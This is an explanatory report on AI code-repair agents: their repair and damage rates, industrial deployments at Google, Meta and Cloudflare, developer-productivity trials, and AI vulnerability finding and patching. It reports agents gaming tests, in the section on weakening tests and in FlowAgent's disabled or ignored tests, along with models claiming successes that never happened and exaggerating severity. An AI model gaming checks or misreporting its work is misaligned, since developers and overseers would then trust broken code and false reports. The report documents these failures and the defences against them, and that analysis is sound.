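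Two numbers describe the process. The repair rate, `a`, is the chance that a round turns a wrong program into a correct one. The damage rate, `b`, is the chance that a round turns a correct program into a wrong one. If a share `q` of the programs is correct now, the share after the next round is

`q(1 − b) + (1 − q)a`

The first part counts correct programs that survive the round, and the second counts wrong ones that the model repairs. The share stops changing when damage and repair balance, so that `qb = (1 − q)a`. Solving for `q` gives the long-run share of correct programs:

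`q = a / (a + b)`

Wang-Lin and colleagues measured the rates in the first two rows of this table using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which made one small edit per round. The third row shows what would happen if the damage rate were far lower.

| Case | Repair rate `a` | Damage rate `b` | Long-run share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that began with a correct program | 0.020 | 0.216 | 8% |
| Runs that began with a wrong program | 0.007 | 0.187 | 4% |
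| Hypothetical: far less damage | 0.020 | 0.001 | 95% |

At the first row's rates, only about a third of initially correct programs would be correct after five rounds. Lowering the damage rate raises the share of programs that are correct in the long run, but it does not speed up repair. At the third row's rates, only 18% of initially wrong programs would be correct after ten rounds.

The formula simplifies by treating every correct program as equally likely to break and every wrong one as equally easy to repair. If that were true, the first two rows would match. The rates also depend on how the model edits. When it rewrote the whole file each time, the rates of repair and damage were usually closer, and in one setting repair was more frequent.

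Some runs cycled between the same versions of a program. In one, the model changed a length calculation from `l - k + 1` to `l - k`, then changed it back in the next round, giving a plausible reason each time. Others alternated indefinitely between a correct program and a wrong one.

Making a model more reluctant to edit can stop it from repairing faults. In a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, Wang-Lin and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that accompanied a verdict of "buggy". When they suppressed it, the model preserved every correct program but stopped repairing the wrong ones.

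Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, use the same two rates to work out when to stop revising. On average, another round does more harm than good once the chance that the program is already correct exceeds `a / (a + b)`. In their main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to revise short Python programs three times, with fresh test results before each revision. After the first revision, 82.0% of the programs were correct. After the second, only 67.3% were, although 84.7% had been correct at some point, so the model had broken programs it had already got right.

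An obvious way to keep a model from damaging correct programs is to save any version that passes the tests and replace it only with another that passes. When Gao and colleagues tried a system of this kind, they saw no more damage to correct programs, but the model repaired fewer of the incorrect ones.

All of these models were small and old by late 2026, and newer ones do far better. In November 2026, Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six models review about a thousand short Python and Java programs and fix the ones they rejected. Measured against corrected labels, the models wrongly rejected 5.9% of the correct programs, and 29% of their edits to those programs broke them or would not run, so the damage rate was about 0.017. The models rejected over 99% of the faulty programs, and their fixes passed the tests in 93% of those cases, or 85% on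 the two strictest test suites, so the repair rate was roughly 0.84 to 0.92. With these rates, the formula gives a long-run share of about 98%.

That is a rough calculation from a single round of review. The comparison is also uneven, because Farrag's models had a written statement of what each program should do and Wang-Lin's did not. Without one, even a capable agent may have to guess whether `l - k` or `l - k + 1` is intended.

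### Agents that weaken the tests

An agent told to make a failing test pass can do so without fixing the fault. For the test with 101 products, it could change the expected answer from 5 to 4, mark the test to be skipped, or add a line to the program that returns 5 when the total is exactly 101. This can happen without any intention to cheat, as it did when GenProg, which had no concept of a test, produced programs that passed by quitting early.

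Benchmarks such as SWE-bench guard against the first two tricks by grading with their own copies of the tests, which the agent never sees. Their scores therefore don't measure how often agents would tamper with tests they could reach. Preventing agents from changing the tests is harder in ordinary work, since developers on most projects expect a repair to include new tests, and a change in behaviour often makes old ones outdated.

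FrontierCode checks the tests that agents write by running them on the original, faulty code, where they have to fail. This rules out tests that always pass and, as Lu and colleagues explain, shows that the agent understood the problem well enough to write a test that detects it.

A test can repeat the agent's own misunderstanding and still fail on the original code and pass on the patched code, as required. Suppose the agent submits the overfitting patch along with a test that expects 6 pages for 102 products. The original code returns 4 and fails, while the patched code returns 6 and passes. The people who write FrontierCode's tasks therefore also try to earn a passing mark with a lazy solution they know is wrong, and tighten the criteria if they succeed.

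Tests can also miss faults because of a mistake in the code that runs them. Farrag found that the published checking code for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, a set of exercises, defined its tests but never ran them. All 533 reference solutions had passed, and so had 252 programs that were supposed to be faulty. Once Farrag ran the tests properly, the faulty programs all failed, and so did 26 of the reference solutions. Running a new suite on code known to be broken would have revealed the mistake in minutes.

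### Generated tests and independent review

A computer can produce test inputs by the million, but it also needs a way to judge the outputs. For `page_count`, two conditions are enough:

`pages × size ≥ total` and `(pages − 1) × size < total`

The first condition ensures that every product fits on a page, and the second rules out an empty last page. A script could test every total up to 10,000 with every page size up to 100, about a million cases, in a few seconds. The overfitting patch would fail at 102 products and 25 to a page, if not sooner. The patch that rounds up, `(total + size - 1) // size`, would pass every test. But the conditions also imply that an empty shop has no pages. If the owner wants an empty shop to show one page, this patch would be wrong even though it passes every test.

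Without such a rule, a tester can give two programs the same inputs and see where their outputs differ. Farrag examined 82 cases in which a model had "fixed" a Python program that the benchmark listed as correct, and the two versions gave different outputs on a generated input. The written requirement allowed that input in 64 of the cases. Among those, the requirement supported the model's version in 57 and the benchmark's in 2. The inputs were kinds that people forget, such as huge integers, accented letters, negative numbers and repeated values. In all, Farrag confirmed faults in 79 programs that had already passed one audit of the labels, so many of the models' apparent false alarms were correct.

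That is encouraging for review by a second model. At the corrected rates, if 10 of every 100 submissions were faulty, a model that was asked for an explanation and a fix would flag nearly all 10, along with about 5 of the 90 correct ones. At the uncorrected rates, false alarms would have seemed nearly three times as common. However, these submissions were short exercises with written requirements. A pull request to a large project contains far more code and usually comes with much less guidance about what is correct.

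Adding another reviewer helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. Gao and colleagues put this as a formula. If the reviewers wrongly accept shares `f₁` and `f₂` of the faulty programs, the share that gets past both is

`f₁ × f₂ + D`

where `D` measures how far their mistakes coincide. Two reviewers that each miss 10% would together miss 1% if their errors were unrelated. If `D` is 0.05, they would miss 6%, so the second reviewer would have removed less than half of the errors. Gao and colleagues cite research showing that models from different companies tend to make related mistakes, so using another company's model as the reviewer does not by itself solve the problem.

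### Formal proof

A formal proof establishes by logic that a program meets a specification for every input, and a computer checks each step. For the patch that rounds up, the argument is short. The total equals `q × size + r`, where `r` is the remainder. If `r` is 0, adding `size - 1` does not complete another page, so the division gives `q`. If `r` is at least 1, it completes exactly one more, so the division gives `q + 1`. Both results satisfy the two conditions above for any total and page size.

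Proofs about real software used to take experts years, so few projects attempted them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude sometimes had to patch bugs first, including some that had gone unnoticed for years. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the size of the proof at a billion lines, far more than anyone could read. A computer checks the proof, but people still need to read the statement it proves.

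In Anthropic's project, a typical statement was that a test program built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is much stronger than passing a test, and memory errors cause many serious security flaws. But such a statement does not mean the library gives the right answers. The original `page_count`, which loses the last page of products, would satisfy the same kind of statement because it never accesses memory it shouldn't.

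The proofs also apply only to programs that do one thing at a time and are compiled for RISC-V processors, which are far less common than the x86 chips in most PCs and servers. The security firm Zellic soon published a checked proof about the whole run of an x86 program under Linux, which the firm believes is the first of its kind to be published (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). Like Anthropic's proofs, it covers the compiled program, so a bug in the compiler cannot undermine it.

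A proof can also go wrong by describing a slightly different program from the one that runs. The argument about rounding up holds only if whole numbers can be as large as necessary, as they can in Python. In Java, an ordinary integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, and adding 24 to a total near that limit produces a negative number of pages. No shop has that many products, but similar mistakes occur in practice. In one round of checks, Farrag found 28 faulty Java programs among supposedly correct translations from Python, many of them wrong because Java treats large or negative numbers differently.

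*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), from a company that sells verification, discusses an engineer at Anthropic who had Claude Opus 5.5 restate a software library in a formal language. A couple of short prompts produced 16 pull requests fixing real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus welcome this as a way of finding bugs, but argue that it does not show the code to be correct, because the model chose both the description of the program and the properties to prove. They write that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to specify and what to assume.

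This supports the checking view, but only for some kinds of fault. "Never read outside this block of memory" is a short rule that applies to almost any program, so machines can prove it for many libraries without anyone having to describe what each library should do. But the rules for taxing an invoice are different for every business, so a company that wanted a proof of its billing code would first have to write them all down.

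## What repair agents achieve in working teams

Companies already use repair agents at large scale, but developers accept only a minority of the fixes. Google's developers applied about one in ten of the fixes that an agent called FlowAgent posted on their code, and Meta's engineers merged about a quarter of the fixes from a similar tool. Many of the unused fixes were probably correct but late or unread, so these rates are a poor measure of how well agents debug. It is less clear whether the agents save time, because the randomised trials so far have covered programming as a whole, and the latest large one had trouble recruiting developers willing to work without AI.

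### Google's FlowAgent

FlowAgent repairs failing tests in code that a Google developer has written but not yet added to the company's shared repository. Because so many projects share that repository, a change to one can break tests in another that the developer has never seen. When someone proposes a change, a central system therefore runs every test that depends on the changed code, and FlowAgent starts automatically if any fail. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes how FlowAgent works and what happened after Google turned it on across the company in October 2025.

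At this stage, a failing test may be out of date. Suppose the shopping site's developer deliberately raises the page size from 25 to 50. A test that expects 5 pages for 101 products now gets 3, and the right repair is to update the test. If the developer had accidentally broken the rounding, the code would need repairing instead. FlowAgent receives the test logs, the developer's description of the change, and instructions noting that a repair may involve updating the values a test expects.

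It handles each failure in five steps:

1. **Filter out poor candidates.** FlowAgent skips code that doesn't compile, tests that were already failing, and "flaky" tests, which pass and fail at random. It also skips changes written by automated tools, changes the developer has already edited again, file types such as images, and anything over 100 files or 1,000 lines.
2. **Search for a repair.** The agent reads, edits, builds and tests in a loop, for at most 100 tool calls and 30 minutes.
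3. **Confirm the result.** If the agent didn't run the tests in its last cycle, the system runs them, because a model may report a success that never happened.
4. **Drop late fixes.** A fix is useless if the developer has edited or submitted the change in the meantime.
5. **Offer the fix.** It appears beside the failed test with a short explanation of the cause. The developer can preview and apply it in either the code review tool or the editor.

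The time limit depends on how quickly developers respond to a failure. After hearing of one, a quarter of developers made their next edit within 7 minutes, and half did within 27 minutes. FlowAgent's successful fixes took a median of 10 minutes, and 90% took less than 26 minutes.

| Stage | Changes | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Had failing tests | 2,567,829 | |
| FlowAgent attempted a fix | 781,874 | 30% |
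| FlowAgent produced a fix | 421,818 | 54% |
| FlowAgent posted the fix | 295,508 | 70% |
| Developer previewed it | 65,069 | 22% |
| Developer applied it | 28,554 | 44% |

Developers therefore applied 9.7% of the posted fixes, which is 3.7% of the attempts. Neither figure measures correctness. Developers never opened 78% of the posted fixes, so they can't have rejected them for being wrong. Some read a correct fix and typed it in by hand, which the usage logs count as not applied. The logs would also count a fix as applied if a developer applied it and then rewrote half of it.

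For a more direct check, three experienced developers reviewed FlowAgent's fixes for 195 randomly chosen failures from 37 teams and judged 131 of them (67%) correct. The developers did not own the code, so they may have misjudged some fixes. The 67% probably doesn't apply to all attempts, because in live use FlowAgent produced any fix, correct or not, for only 54% of the changes it tried.

FlowAgent used a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, that Google had trained further on its own code. Ziftci and colleagues expect newer models to complete many of the repairs FlowAgent failed to finish. A better model would not by itself get developers to open the fixes they now ignore.

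### Why developers declined fixes

Some fixes made the tests pass by disabling them. In one, the agent marked the failing test to be ignored, and in another it wrapped the check in code that discarded the error. The final test run cannot catch this, since a disabled test doesn't fail. Other fixes undid the developer's change. The agent did these things despite instructions not to. Ziftci and colleagues were adding a step to look for such fixes.

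Other fixes were nearly right. In one case, a test should have required exactly three messages, but the agent wrote "more than two". A developer who sees a patch like this learns where the problem is and may find it quicker to type the correct line than to apply the patch and edit it. This may be why developers applied 60% of the fixes they previewed in the editor, where further changes are easy, but only 38% of those they previewed in the review tool.

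A lot of the agent's good work was wasted because it arrived too late. One developer had spent all day tracing a failure through several layers of software before seeing that FlowAgent had the right answer. The system also discarded 126,310 fixes, 30% of all those the agent produced, before any developer could see them, because the code had since changed. Several people asked for a sign that the agent was still working, so that they could decide whether to wait. These accounts come from interviews with nine volunteers and a look at some of the unused fixes, so they don't show how often fixes went unused for each reason.

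Even at one in ten, the tool may be worthwhile, because ignoring a suggestion costs almost nothing. Developers applied 28,554 fixes and opened another 36,515 without applying them. If an applied fix saves `s` minutes on average and a declined one wastes `c` minutes, developers come out ahead when

`28,554 × s > 36,515 × c`

or when `s` is more than about 1.3 times `c`. If a declined fix takes two minutes to read, each applied fix has to save only about two and a half. This leaves out the harm done by wrong fixes that someone applied. It also leaves out computing, which came to 643 billion tokens, or over 22 million for each change with an applied fix. Developers told Ziftci and colleagues that the agent saved them time, but the company's published figures don't include a measurement of `s`.

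### Repairs to code that is already in use

A fault found later is harder to deal with, because the developer who caused it has moved on to other work and another person may have to review the repair. In 2018 Meta, then called Facebook, began sending its engineers repairs written by SapFix, a tool that did not use a large language model. Meta's later Engineering Agent uses one. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes how a bot detects a failing test in merged code, tries to find the change that broke it, and assigns the problem to an engineer. The agent, built on Meta's Llama models, then writes a patch. If the patch passes the tests and a second model approves it, an engineer receives it for review.

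From February to April 2025, Meta's agent published 1,589 patches. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them (81%) and merged 405, or 25.5% of those published. The rate for Google's FlowAgent was lower, at 9.7%, mostly because people looked at a smaller share of its fixes. Meta sent each patch to a particular engineer as a review request, while Google showed its fixes as optional suggestions, and developers opened 22% of them. Of the patches that someone looked at, Meta's engineers merged 31.5% and Google's developers applied 44%. These two rates are only roughly comparable, because applying a fix to unfinished work is a smaller commitment than merging one.

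The same break-even calculation is less favourable at Meta. Engineers reviewed 880 patches without merging them, so to break even, each merged patch had to save more than 2.2 times the time taken by an unsuccessful review. Reviews also take longer when the reviewer doesn't know the code. Some engineers replied that they had no context for the patch and asked colleagues to take it.

Maddila and colleagues sorted 100 of the engineers' comments by theme. The largest group, 47, concerned tests that were flaky or that someone had already fixed. Meta responded by checking, before the agent started, that a test failed reliably and that no person had already prepared a fix. Another 11 comments were about patches that made sense in the code but not in the live system, such as one that would have removed a setting still in use. In 19, engineers said that a partly correct patch had still helped, for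 example by pointing to the right file, a benefit that a merge rate doesn't measure.

The second model was a weak filter. It rejected 83 of the 244 patches that engineers had labelled as acceptable or not, and 72 of those rejections were right. But the published rates imply that it also passed about 115 patches the engineers considered unacceptable, along with 46 good ones, so reviewers still had to do most of the judging.

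Google has a separate agent, Passerine, for bugs in its issue tracker. Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, tested it on 178 bugs that people had already fixed, giving it 20 attempts at each with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The results depended on who had reported the bug:

| Reported by | Bugs | At least one patch passed the tests | At least one patch matched the real fix |
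|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tools | 100 | 73% | 43% |
| People | 78 | 25.6% | 17.9% |

Bug reports from automatic tools usually explain how to reproduce a failure, while people may describe only a symptom. In a sample of Google's bug reports, 18% contained two or more terms that looked like names from the code, compared with about 60% in SWE-bench. Benchmark scores could therefore be a poor guide to results at Google. When an agent succeeds within 20 attempts, someone still has to pick out the good patch.

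In a later version, Google tried to automate that choice. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) describes two added filters. Before the agent starts, a model estimates from the bug report whether a repair attempt is likely to succeed. After the agent produces a patch, a model uses the report and the original code to describe what a correct fix should do, then checks the patch against that description.

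On 174 bugs reported by people, a single attempt with Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the hidden test 11% of the time. Among the patches that survived both filters, 35% passed at a moderate setting and 53% at a strict one. For 198 crashes that the agent had tackled in live use, the second filter alone raised the share of acceptable patches from 38% to 62%. The filters make it more likely that a patch is worth a reviewer's time, which is the scarce resource if the checking view is right. They don't repair any additional bugs, and stricter settings leave more bugs without a patch.

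### Astro's bug reports

Cloudflare's system for Astro, an open-source framework for building websites, takes reports from the public. In *How we built a software factory to drive Astro's GitHub issue count*, Phillips describes four agents that work in turn. The first reproduces the failure, the second looks for the cause, the third checks whether the behaviour is a fault or intended, and the fourth writes the fix. Each works separately and passes a written report to the next, because a single agent tended to force a fix even when there was no bug.

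The system then publishes a trial version of Astro containing the fix and asks the person who reported the problem to install it. If that person confirms that the fix works, the system opens a pull request. This is a better check than most repair agents get, because the fix is tested by someone who had the problem. But the reporter can't tell whether the fix has broken something for other users.

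While fixing a group of related bugs in the feature that updates a page as a developer edits it, the agent kept changing the same condition. Each change fixed the reported bug but caused regressions elsewhere, because no test covered the condition. The agent stopped making the mistake after the maintainers added a comment explaining why the condition was there. The comment recorded part of what Naur called the program's theory, and in this case the maintainers could write that part down in a few lines once they knew it was missing.

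InfoQ's *Cloudflare Cuts Astro GitHub Issues by 85% with AI Agents* (2026) reports that open issues fell from over 200 to about 30. Phillips says that the team did not close old reports automatically. The number could have fallen because the agents fixed bugs, because they identified reports that weren't bugs, or because the maintainers worked harder on the backlog. Cloudflare doesn't give separate figures for these or for the maintainers' hours, and it promotes the software behind the system. The account is good evidence that a small team can clear a backlog with agents' help, but weaker evidence about how much of the work the agents did.

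### Do developers save time?

METR's first trial is the best-known evidence that AI can slow developers down. According to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and tasks took 19% longer. The trial took place in the first half of 2025, before coding agents were widely used.

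METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the researchers don't trust the result. The table gives the estimates from both trials with their confidence intervals.

| Trial and developers | Change in time with AI | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
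| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant never finished any of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR (2026) had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Participants who ran an agent while working on something else found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR believes the real savings were larger than its estimates, because AI would have sped up the missing people and tasks the most.

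A reanalysis offers some support for that. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated that AI made tasks 6% faster overall and 12% faster where the developer had predicted a large benefit. If developers can predict this even roughly, holding back the promising tasks would lower the average speedup. The slowdown METR found in 2025 was also imprecise. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* applied the variation usually seen between medical or economic trials to that result, and found that repeat trials could show large speedups or large slowdowns even with the same AI models.

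Fixing the task in advance avoids some of these problems. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, each participant had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's final result in about 4.4 hours, 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much either helps a person who would otherwise work alone. It also tested speeding up a correct program, which is a different task from debugging.

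Surveys give higher figures. In May 2026, METR reported on a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimates of the change in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR warned of reasons to doubt the size of the effect. Such estimates also combine gains with losses, so they can't show how many hours people spend debugging AI-written code.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), the largest field study, used records from 718 companies between January 2021 and March 2026. It compared changes in output at companies that adopted AI tools with changes over the same period at companies that had not yet adopted them. After companies adopted agents, developers added 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. The number of issues they resolved, meaning tasks finished and put into use, did not clearly rise, and the data rule out an increase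 of more than 12%. The issues did not seem to get bigger either.

Chen and Stratton trace the gap to code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision, as the checking view predicts. But companies chose when to adopt, so early adopters may have differed in other ways, and the data end before the mid-2026 models appeared. The resolved issues include new features as well as repairs, and METR's trials also let developers bring whatever work they had. These averages would look the same whether agents saved a lot of time on faults and little on features, or the reverse.

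### A field trial of repair agents

A company that already runs a repair agent could measure its effect without asking anyone to give up AI. The agent would try to fix every suitable failure as usual, but the company would show developers the fix in only a random half of cases. Developers could not keep promising failures out of the trial, because failures would enter it as they occurred. The comparison would have to include every failure in both halves, even those with a late or wrong fix. Developers tend to apply the fixes that are easiest to check, so counting only applied fixes would skew the result.

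Such a trial needs to be large. If developers apply one fix in ten and each applied fix saves 20 minutes, the average saving is two minutes per posted fix, and repair times vary by far more than that. Google posted enough fixes in a year to detect a difference of this size, but a small firm would post too few.

Randomising single failures would miss effects that build up slowly. Developers who expect a fix may stop looking for causes themselves, and a large number of patches can delay the review of other changes. The company should therefore also assign whole teams to work with or without the repair agent for several months, while all teams keep their other AI tools.

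The main measure should be the total human time spent on each repair that lasts, including time spent writing, reviewing and later correcting it. The company should record this separately for broken tests, faults that users report, and new features. After six months, it should count how many repairs were reversed and how many failures came back. Engineers who own the code should also judge a sample of repairs without knowing who or what wrote them.

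METR distinguishes between the time AI saves on tasks people did before, the time it saves on tasks they do now, and the change in the value of their work. A team with a cheap repair agent may start fixing minor faults that it used to ignore, which would increase the number of repairs without helping users much. The trial should therefore record how serious each fault was. If reviewing and reworking patches took up most of the time saved on writing them, checking would limit how much time AI saves on repairs, as it does in programming generally.

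## Are security flaws fixed as fast as AI finds them?

Open-source maintainers are fixing security flaws much more slowly than AI is finding them. As of 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 suspected flaws to open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629. Companies that repair their own code seem to do much better. AI has made flaws easy to find and often quick to patch, but people still decide which reports matter, approve the repairs and get them to users.

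### How security flaws differ from other faults

A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a fault that lets someone do what the software should prevent, such as reading another customer's data. Such flaws suit AI agents well in one way, because if an agent can make a program crash or reveal protected data, nobody has to tell it what the program should have done. The same demonstration can test the patch, although a patch that blocks it may leave a closely related flaw open.

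Delay is more harmful with security flaws than with ordinary faults. A wrong page count does about the same harm every week until someone corrects it, but a security flaw can do great damage within a day of an attacker learning about it. Whoever finds a flaw therefore usually tells the maintainers privately. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a convention of publishing the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users have time to update.

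Updating is slow because the software is installed in so many places. The owner of the shopping site can correct `page_count` for every customer at once. But curl, an open-source program for transferring data, has billions of installations, many of them inside other companies' products. Each of those companies has to adopt the corrected version and pass it on.

### From a finding to an installed fix

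Seven things have to happen between finding a flaw and protecting the people who use the software:

| Stage | What has to happen | What AI had changed by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The finder tells the maintainers | Reports are quick to write but long to read |
| Confirm | Someone reproduces the problem and decides whether it is a security flaw | Reproducing is much easier, but deciding is still slow |
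| Rank | Someone judges how serious it is | Little, because models tend to exaggerate |
| Patch | Someone writes a repair | Much faster in tests and at some companies |
| Review | A maintainer checks the repair | No clear gain |
| Release | The project publishes a new version | Some vendors ship many more fixes at once |
| Install | Users update their copies | No clear gain |

The largest change was in finding the flaws, which comes before all of these stages. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

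Reproducing a flaw has also become easier. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, writes in *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) that building a demonstration used to be a complicated part of reporting a flaw and is now "just a prompt or two". The maintainers' work has not shrunk in the same way. In his slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), he writes that assessing a report takes hours to days, and that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem.

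Severity ratings can't help a busy maintainer decide where to start if nearly everything is rated urgent. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

Healthcare organisations take 491 days on average to patch software, according to an official at a US health research agency cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*. If that is right, writing a patch in an hour instead of a week makes little difference to a hospital.

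### The AI Cyber Challenge

The closest thing to a controlled test is the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of C and Java code and tried to patch the flaws they found, without human help. The organisers had planted 70 flaws, so they knew what there was to find. The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. The results come from DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* and CyberScoop.

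| Flaws | Found | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| 70 planted | 54 | 43 |
| Real, in C code | 6 | 0 |
| Real, in Java code | 12 | 11 |

A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152 in computing. These results combine all seven teams, so no single system necessarily did as well. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15 (DARPA, 2024). The share of found flaws that they patched rose from 68% to 80%, though the two rounds used different code.

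Six flaws are too few to show that these systems could not patch C code. Newer systems probably can, since DebugHarness patched most of the C and C++ flaws in its tests.

The contest only required systems to find flaws and write patches, so nobody had to persuade a maintainer that a flaw mattered, wait for a release or get users to update. The 80% therefore measures how well the systems wrote patches, and it would overstate how many flaws they could fix in real projects. DARPA later offered the finalists prizes for working with maintainers to find and fix flaws in important real software. The finalists had found 83 flaws by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

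### Tools that write the fix

Several companies now sell or run agents that patch security flaws. Google DeepMind announced one, CodeMender, in October 2025. It looks for the cause of a flaw, writes a patch and checks it automatically before a person reviews it. Google said CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. That figure counts only successes, so it doesn't show how often the agent failed or how many flaws still needed fixing.

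Microsoft's Copilot Autofix starts from an alert raised by a scanning tool. Jiang (2026) explains in *Introducing Agentic Autofix for code and dependencies* that the agent studies the project's code and proposes a change, and the team decides whether to merge it. The product also ranks alerts by predicted likelihood of attack, which could help teams decide which to fix first. Microsoft's announcement includes no success rate.

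Anthropic says customers used its product Claude Security to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its launch. The company attributes the speed largely to customers fixing their own code, so they didn't have to go through volunteers. Automatic patches also need checking for new flaws. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) cites work by 1Password and Veracode, which both sell security products, showing that AI-written patches can introduce security risks.

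### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, so they could check their own software. This programme, Project Glasswing, had about 50 partners in its first weeks. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself.

The partners' results are hard to judge from outside. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic said in October that the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, based on a survey of only some of them. That figure doesn't show how many flaws they fixed. At least one partner, Mozilla, kept pace, finding and fixing 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser.

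For open-source projects, Anthropic publishes its counts on a dashboard. A message hosted by Openwall (2026) preserves some of the May figures.

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

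The share of reports with a known patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, while the number of reports without one tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic's report total grew by about 21 a day and the patch total by about 3 a day. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the November total leaves out many reports that proved to be duplicates, so maintainers received more reports than it shows.

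Not all of those 4,458 reports describe flaws that need fixing. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at their request, and warns that they may include false alarms. Maintainers also had little time to deal with the newest reports. In May, serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, compared with 45 minutes in DARPA's contest, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

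Many findings never reach a maintainer. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates, and Anthropic had confirmed flaws that it lacked the capacity to report. Anthropic calls human triage and review "the rate limiting step".

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts even fewer fixes. Its total is 217, only 15 more than in September, although the models had added 11,813 findings in between. According to Cornelißen, the counts differ because VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, used the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while the 629 includes every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they answered the report. The higher number is probably the better estimate, but VulnCheck's main point holds with either one.

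VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are real. That rate covers only the 17% of candidates that the outside firms had reviewed. The 94.2% also includes flaws that someone had already reported or that the maintainers would never fix.

### Checked reports with a proposed fix

In November 2026, GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, published results from Codename MDASH, a pilot that did more of the work before contacting maintainers. The pilot turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 private reports for six open-source projects, according to Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*.

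According to *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, a Microsoft model scanned the code and GitHub's security staff removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked by hand that each problem was real and worked out a specific fix. This took the team about two days per project. By 15 November, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached an official release.

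The fix rate of 56% is far above the 12% for Anthropic's open-source reports. The difference probably isn't due to a lighter load, because the six projects received about 16 reports each, roughly twice the average in Anthropic's programme. But they are well-known projects that had received money from a GitHub security fund, so they may have had more time and interest than most. Even in these projects, 41 of the 55 fixes had not yet been released to users.

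A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program in the pilot, said that understanding a security report had usually taken 30 to 60 minutes before repair could start, and that checked reports with advice were much quicker to handle. A maintainer of Netty, another project in the pilot, said that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to fixing them, which depended on the maintainers' limited time.

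### AI reports at curl

The curl project shows how the burden on maintainers changed as the models improved. In September 2025, it was receiving three or four security reports a week, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). Most did not identify a real security problem. Many AI-written reports from this period described functions that did not exist and crashes that never happened. These bogus reports became such a problem that curl stopped paying rewards for reports on 1 February 2026, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026).

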